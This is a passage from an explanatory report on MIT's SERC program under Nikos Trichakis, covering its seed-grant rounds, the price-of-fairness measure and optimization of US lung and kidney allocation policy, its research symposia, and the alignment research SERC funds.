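Neither winner came from a computing department, which suggests that the prize reaches students whom SERC's course material might miss. Judges can reward vivid, well-argued essays but can't check whether the futures they describe will happen. An essay contest also suits students who already write well. These limits are acceptable for a prize that asks people to imagine something, and the panel's questions give the finalists at least one chance to defend what they imagined.

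The contest was already running when Trichakis joined SERC in 2024. The 2025 and 2026 rounds took place while he helped lead SERC, but no available source names him as a judge or organizer.

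## Research grants, the yearly symposium and the kidney allocation project

Trichakis's role is more visible in SERC's research grants than in its student programs. In July 2024, SERC announced its first seed grants, small awards that let researchers start a project. Trichakis has spoken publicly for the grants in every round, and one of the first sixteen went to one of his own projects.

### Three rounds of seed grants

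SERC invites proposals from researchers across MIT, and faculty reviewers choose among the proposals. Most project leads are professors. In 2024, five of the sixteen projects paired a professor with a doctoral student, postdoc or other researcher.

*Inaugural SERC seed grants aim to advance ethical and responsible computing practices* (Park, 2024) announced the first round. The figures for the second and third rounds come from *Second round of SERC seed grants awarded to MIT scholars* (Diehl, 2025) and *SERC awards third round of seed grants to MIT researchers* (Diehl, 2026). The success rates are approximate because MIT rounds the number of proposals.

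| Round | Proposals | Projects funded | Success rate | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nearly 70 | 16 | About 23% | Up to $100,000 |
| 2025 | Over 65 | 8 | About 12% | Up to $75,000 |
| 2026 | Over 70 | 8 | About 11% | Up to $92,000 |

An applicant's chances fell by about half after the first round, though the number of applicants barely changed.

The dollar limits could apply to each project or to the whole round, since all three announcements have wording like "eight projects have been selected to receive up to $75,000". A limit per project is more plausible, because $100,000 divided among sixteen projects would be $6,250 each, too little to pay for much research. If the limit is per project, the most SERC could have spent on a round fell from $1.6 million in 2024 to $600,000 in 2025, then rose to $736,000.

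Trichakis told Park that the grants should "spark innovation and creativity", and that he hoped the projects would lead to larger ones with a lasting effect on how people practice computing. A good test of the program would be how many of the 2024 projects later won bigger grants or changed what someone outside the project does. MIT doesn't appear to have published a count.

### Whose judgment the awards reflect

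Both associate deans have presented the awards as reflecting the view of MIT as a whole. Hare told MIT in 2025 that the funded work was "kind of a collective community judgment" about the most exciting research in the field. Trichakis went further in 2026, telling Diehl that the projects were the research MIT "collectively believes will make the biggest difference".

A committee of 20, with members from all five MIT schools and the college, chose the 2024 projects, according to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *MIT Ethics of Computing Research Symposium 2025* (2025). Two faculty panels, also drawn from all five schools and the college, reviewed the 2025 proposals. The 2026 announcement mentions only "a broad faculty panel".

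Reviewers can choose only among the people who apply, and MIT has not named the reviewers or explained how it picked them. Twenty reviewers made a careful committee decision when they agreed on sixteen of seventy proposals, but it's a stretch to call that what a university believes. Hare's version is easier to defend because he qualified it with "kind of."

One of the 2024 grants went to "Analytics for Fair and Efficient Kidney Transplant Allocation", led by Trichakis, then interim associate dean of SERC, and Dimitris Bertsimas, an operations researcher at MIT. MIT says the committee chose the winners. Neither MIT's account nor the announcements mention a recusal rule to keep people with a stake in a proposal out of the decision on it, and a search for one found nothing. The public record doesn't show whether Trichakis took part in the selection or how the committee handled his proposal.

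### The price of fairness

The kidney project grew out of a question Trichakis has worked on since his doctorate: how much benefit does a society give up when it insists on dividing something fairly? In 2011 he, Bertsimas and Vivek Farias introduced a measure of this, the price of fairness. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) defines it as the relative loss from choosing a fair solution over the one with the highest total benefit:

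price of fairness = (highest possible total − total under the fair rule) ÷ highest possible total

Suppose there are 30 kidneys and two groups of patients of equal size. A kidney adds ten years of life for someone in group A and five for someone in group B. Giving every kidney to group A adds 300 years, the highest possible total.

Max-min fairness makes the worse-off group as well off as possible. Here that means 10 kidneys for group A and 20 for group B, so each group gains 100 years. The total is 200 years, and the price of fairness is (300 − 200) ÷ 300, or about 33 percent.

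Another rule, proportional fairness, moves kidneys from one group to the other as long as the receiving group's percentage gain is larger than the other group's percentage loss. It stops when each group has 15 kidneys, which adds 225 years in total, 25 percent less than the maximum. The formula gives this loss for each rule, but someone still has to decide which rule is fair.

Alabama Public Radio (2012) reported that an early kidney model by Trichakis and his colleagues was just as fair as the formula doctors were using and far more efficient. If the model was right, patients were losing years of life under the existing formula without any gain in fairness.

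### How the method searches for a policy

The method is easiest to follow in the team's earlier work on lungs. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for who is offered a donated organ. A nonprofit, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), has run the network since 1984. In 2018 the OPTN decided to allocate every type of organ through a points system called continuous distribution.

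Under the lung version, each patient gets a score on six attributes:

- how long they would probably live with a transplant
- how long they would probably live without one
- how close they are to the donor's hospital
- how hard it is to find them a biological match
- whether they are a child
- whether they once donated an organ themselves

The system multiplies each of a patient's scores by a weight, adds the results, and ranks the patient with the most points first. If the weight on distance is large enough, a nearby patient can rank above a sicker one.

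OPTN committees used to pick some weights, simulate the results, and try again if they looked bad. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, reversed the order. The committee first debates the outcomes it wants, and software then looks for weights that produce them. Bertsimas and Trichakis were both on the team. The search works like this:

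1. Draw the six weights at random, many times over, to create a large set of possible policies.
2. Run each policy through a simulator based on real donors and patients. Record the deaths, travel distances and transplant rates.
3. For each outcome, fit a simple formula that predicts it from the weights. Predicted deaths, for example, equal b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + … + b₆w₆ + c, where the w's are the weights and the regression supplies the other numbers.
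4. Find the weights with the fewest predicted deaths that keep every other outcome within a set limit.
5. Change one limit a little and solve again. Repeating this shows how many deaths each change would cause or prevent.

The third step makes the rest practical because the simulator is slow, while a computer can solve a problem made of these simple formulas within seconds. But the formulas are approximations, so the chosen policy meets the limits only approximately.

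The limits define how fair the policy must be. In the team's worked example, the gap in transplant rates between age groups can't exceed 0.36 transplants per patient-year, which was the gap under the policy then in force. Similar limits apply to gender, height and blood type. If loosening one of them would prevent ten deaths, the committee can debate whether keeping it is worth those deaths.

For lungs, the most useful finding was that setting the weight on distance below about 10 percent made organs travel farther while hardly any more patients survived. Above 10 percent, deaths rose quickly. The committee chose 10 percent. It also kept the weight for blood type at 5 percent, because a higher weight helped patients with type O, who are harder to match, but widened the gaps between blood groups.

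The national lung policy with these weights took effect on March 9, 2023. In simulation, policies designed this way led to over 100 fewer waiting-list deaths a year than the old policy, with the same median travel distance. The simulator used data from 2009 to 2011, so this is a prediction for patients from those years, not a count of lives saved.

### From six hours to 15 seconds

Kidneys are harder to model because a patient who turns one down can stay on dialysis and wait for a better one. The project therefore needed a model of which offers patients accept, according to the MIT Sloan Health Systems Initiative's *Developing New Models to Inform a Proposed Policy*. The project's aims include fewer discarded kidneys, fewer deaths on the waiting list and smaller gaps between groups of patients.

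It also needed a faster simulator. MIT reported that Bertsimas's new algorithm took 14 seconds for a task that usually took six hours. The task is to simulate one year of allocation under one policy, not to match kidneys to patients in hospitals. In *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) put the new time at about 15 seconds and the old one at more than six hours. The new simulator uses the same underlying model of the transplant system as the old one, so the speed doesn't come from simplifying the model, and any faults in the model remain.

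The team presented results from 50,000 policy simulations. Running them one after another would have taken about 34 years at six hours each, but takes less than nine days at 15 seconds each.

UNOS has used the work. James Alcorn, its senior policy strategist, said in a video shown at SERC's 2025 symposium that evaluating a handful of policy scenarios used to take a couple of months, and that evaluating thousands now takes minutes. Alcorn co-wrote both the lung and kidney papers, so he isn't an independent judge, but he is well placed to know how UNOS works. The OPTN's kidney committee worked with the team and had a website where members could run the optimization.

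The kidney project has so far achieved less than the one for lungs. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* describes a policy still in development, and there is no sign that a national kidney policy based on the project has taken effect. The OPTN often needs more than six months to write a policy and then years to implement it, and faster simulation helps mainly with the writing.

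### The objection to optimizing fairness

The main objection to choosing a fairness rule by optimization is that people waiting for an organ are owed a fair procedure as well as good results, and they can't judge a procedure they don't understand. *“Just” accuracy?* argues more generally that accuracy in medical AI matters most if justice is about outcomes, but that procedural fairness requires explanation. If a patient's group did worse under the chosen policy, it is a poor answer to say that the policy did best of the 50,000 tried.

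In *Ethics-by-design*, Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas, Cohen and colleagues (2022), including Trichakis, respond by bringing ethics in at the start. They propose combining ethical theory, data and the views of the people affected. On their account, the committee makes the value judgments and the software calculates their consequences. People also find it easier to argue about deaths and transplant rates than about whether a weight should be 10 or 15 percent.

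This is a good answer to the complaint about explanation. The search is complicated, but it produces a points formula that a doctor can go through line by line with a patient, which nobody can do with a large neural network.

It is less convincing about what the committee leaves out. A group has no protection unless a limit covers it, and the lung example had limits for age, gender, height and blood type but none for race or income. The limits also came from the old policy, so an unfair gap could survive unless the committee asked for a smaller one. Some unfairness has causes other than the weights. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* points out that patients may join the waiting list in more than one place, which helps those who can afford to relocate.

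Doctors may also change how they treat patients once they know the formula. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) applies Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. If a certain heart pump raises a patient's priority, doctors have a reason to use it on patients who could manage without it, and long use of one such pump is associated with bleeding. A policy that looks best on past data could do worse after hospitals adapt to it. The kidney project predicts how patients respond to offers, but MIT Sloan's description doesn't mention modeling whether doctors change treatments to gain points.

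### The symposium from 2023 to 2026

Bertsimas and Trichakis spoke at SERC's first research symposium on April 18, 2023, about a year before Trichakis joined SERC's leadership. The other speakers included economists, an anthropologist and computer scientists. One panel discussed how to teach ethics to students with easy access to generative AI. MIT News reported that Huttenlocher told the audience people would need "new conceptual maps" for the changes AI was bringing.

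MIT called the 2026 symposium the third, so there seems to have been none in 2024. Since 2025, the symposium has mainly been a place for grant recipients to present their work. Trichakis told MIT that SERC wanted to show the research and "invite the community to be part of the conversation".

Fifteen of the sixteen projects from 2024 were on the symposium program on May 1, 2025. Adam Berinsky and Gabrielle Péloquin-Skulski had tested labels on AI-generated social media posts. A label about how an image was made reduced belief in both false and true posts. Catherine D'Ignazio and Nikki Stevens had planned a framework for involving communities in AI development and ended up with a "rolling public think tank" of 25 researchers, who wrote more than 20 position papers.

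The symposium on April 30, 2026, featured all eight projects from the 2025 round, student posters and a keynote by the Cornell computer scientist Jon Kleinberg. He talked about chess engines that share a game with a human partner. The engine can reach a strong position by following a plan its partner can't see, but the human then has trouble using that position when taking over. The same problem could arise whenever software hands an unfinished task back to a person.

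A panel on AI in education discussed whether students use AI to support their learning or to avoid the struggle that learning requires. Panelists suggested cutting some core content, giving students a say in how classes use AI, and designing AI tools that encourage critical thinking.

### Work on AI alignment

SERC has funded work on AI alignment since its first round of grants, when Joshua Tenenbaum and Sydney Levine received one to study how AI could follow the norms people use to cooperate.

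In 2025 the political scientists Bernardo Zacka and Bailey Flanigan received a grant for "A New Criterion for AI Alignment: Moral Meshing". Flanigan also holds a post in computer science. They are studying what goes wrong when an algorithm takes over decisions from a bureaucracy, and how to make the algorithm better fit people's moral values. For example, a clerk in a benefits office may accept a late form from someone who has just left the hospital, even though the written rule makes no exception. A program that applied the rule exactly as its designers asked would turn that person away, making the office harsher.

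Zacka and Flanigan presented this work at the 2026 symposium, then joined a panel on alignment with Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an MIT computer scientist, moderated. MIT News doesn't report what Barak said. It describes the panelists as optimistic overall and reports no direct clash, but Zacka, Flanigan and Gabriel disagreed about where the main problem lies.

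Gabriel compared a good AI system to a judge, who should have good character but still has to interpret the rules. On this view, AI should follow people's instructions and use its character to work out what they mean. Flanigan thought the most important question was who is entitled to govern different AI systems. Zacka thought it was urgent to understand "the wisdom contained in the systems we are replacing".

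Flanigan's question seems the most basic of the three, because Gabriel's judge needs a legitimate source of rules. A judge who faithfully interprets orders isn't much comfort if the person giving them has no right to. Zacka's point is a problem for Gabriel too, since a system can't interpret a practice that nobody wrote down. It also complicates Flanigan's position, because even people with every right to govern a system may not know what the old one did well until it is gone.

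In August 2026, Hadfield-Menell received a grant for work related to Flanigan's question. The project will develop and test an AI-assisted tool that helps a group write a model specification, a document that describes how an AI system should behave. AI companies mostly write these documents themselves. The tool could let a city council or a school board write its own, but someone would still have to decide who belongs in the group. The AI assistant might also bias the text toward its own phrasing and judgments. Researchers could check for this by giving similar groups different assistants, or none, and comparing their documents.
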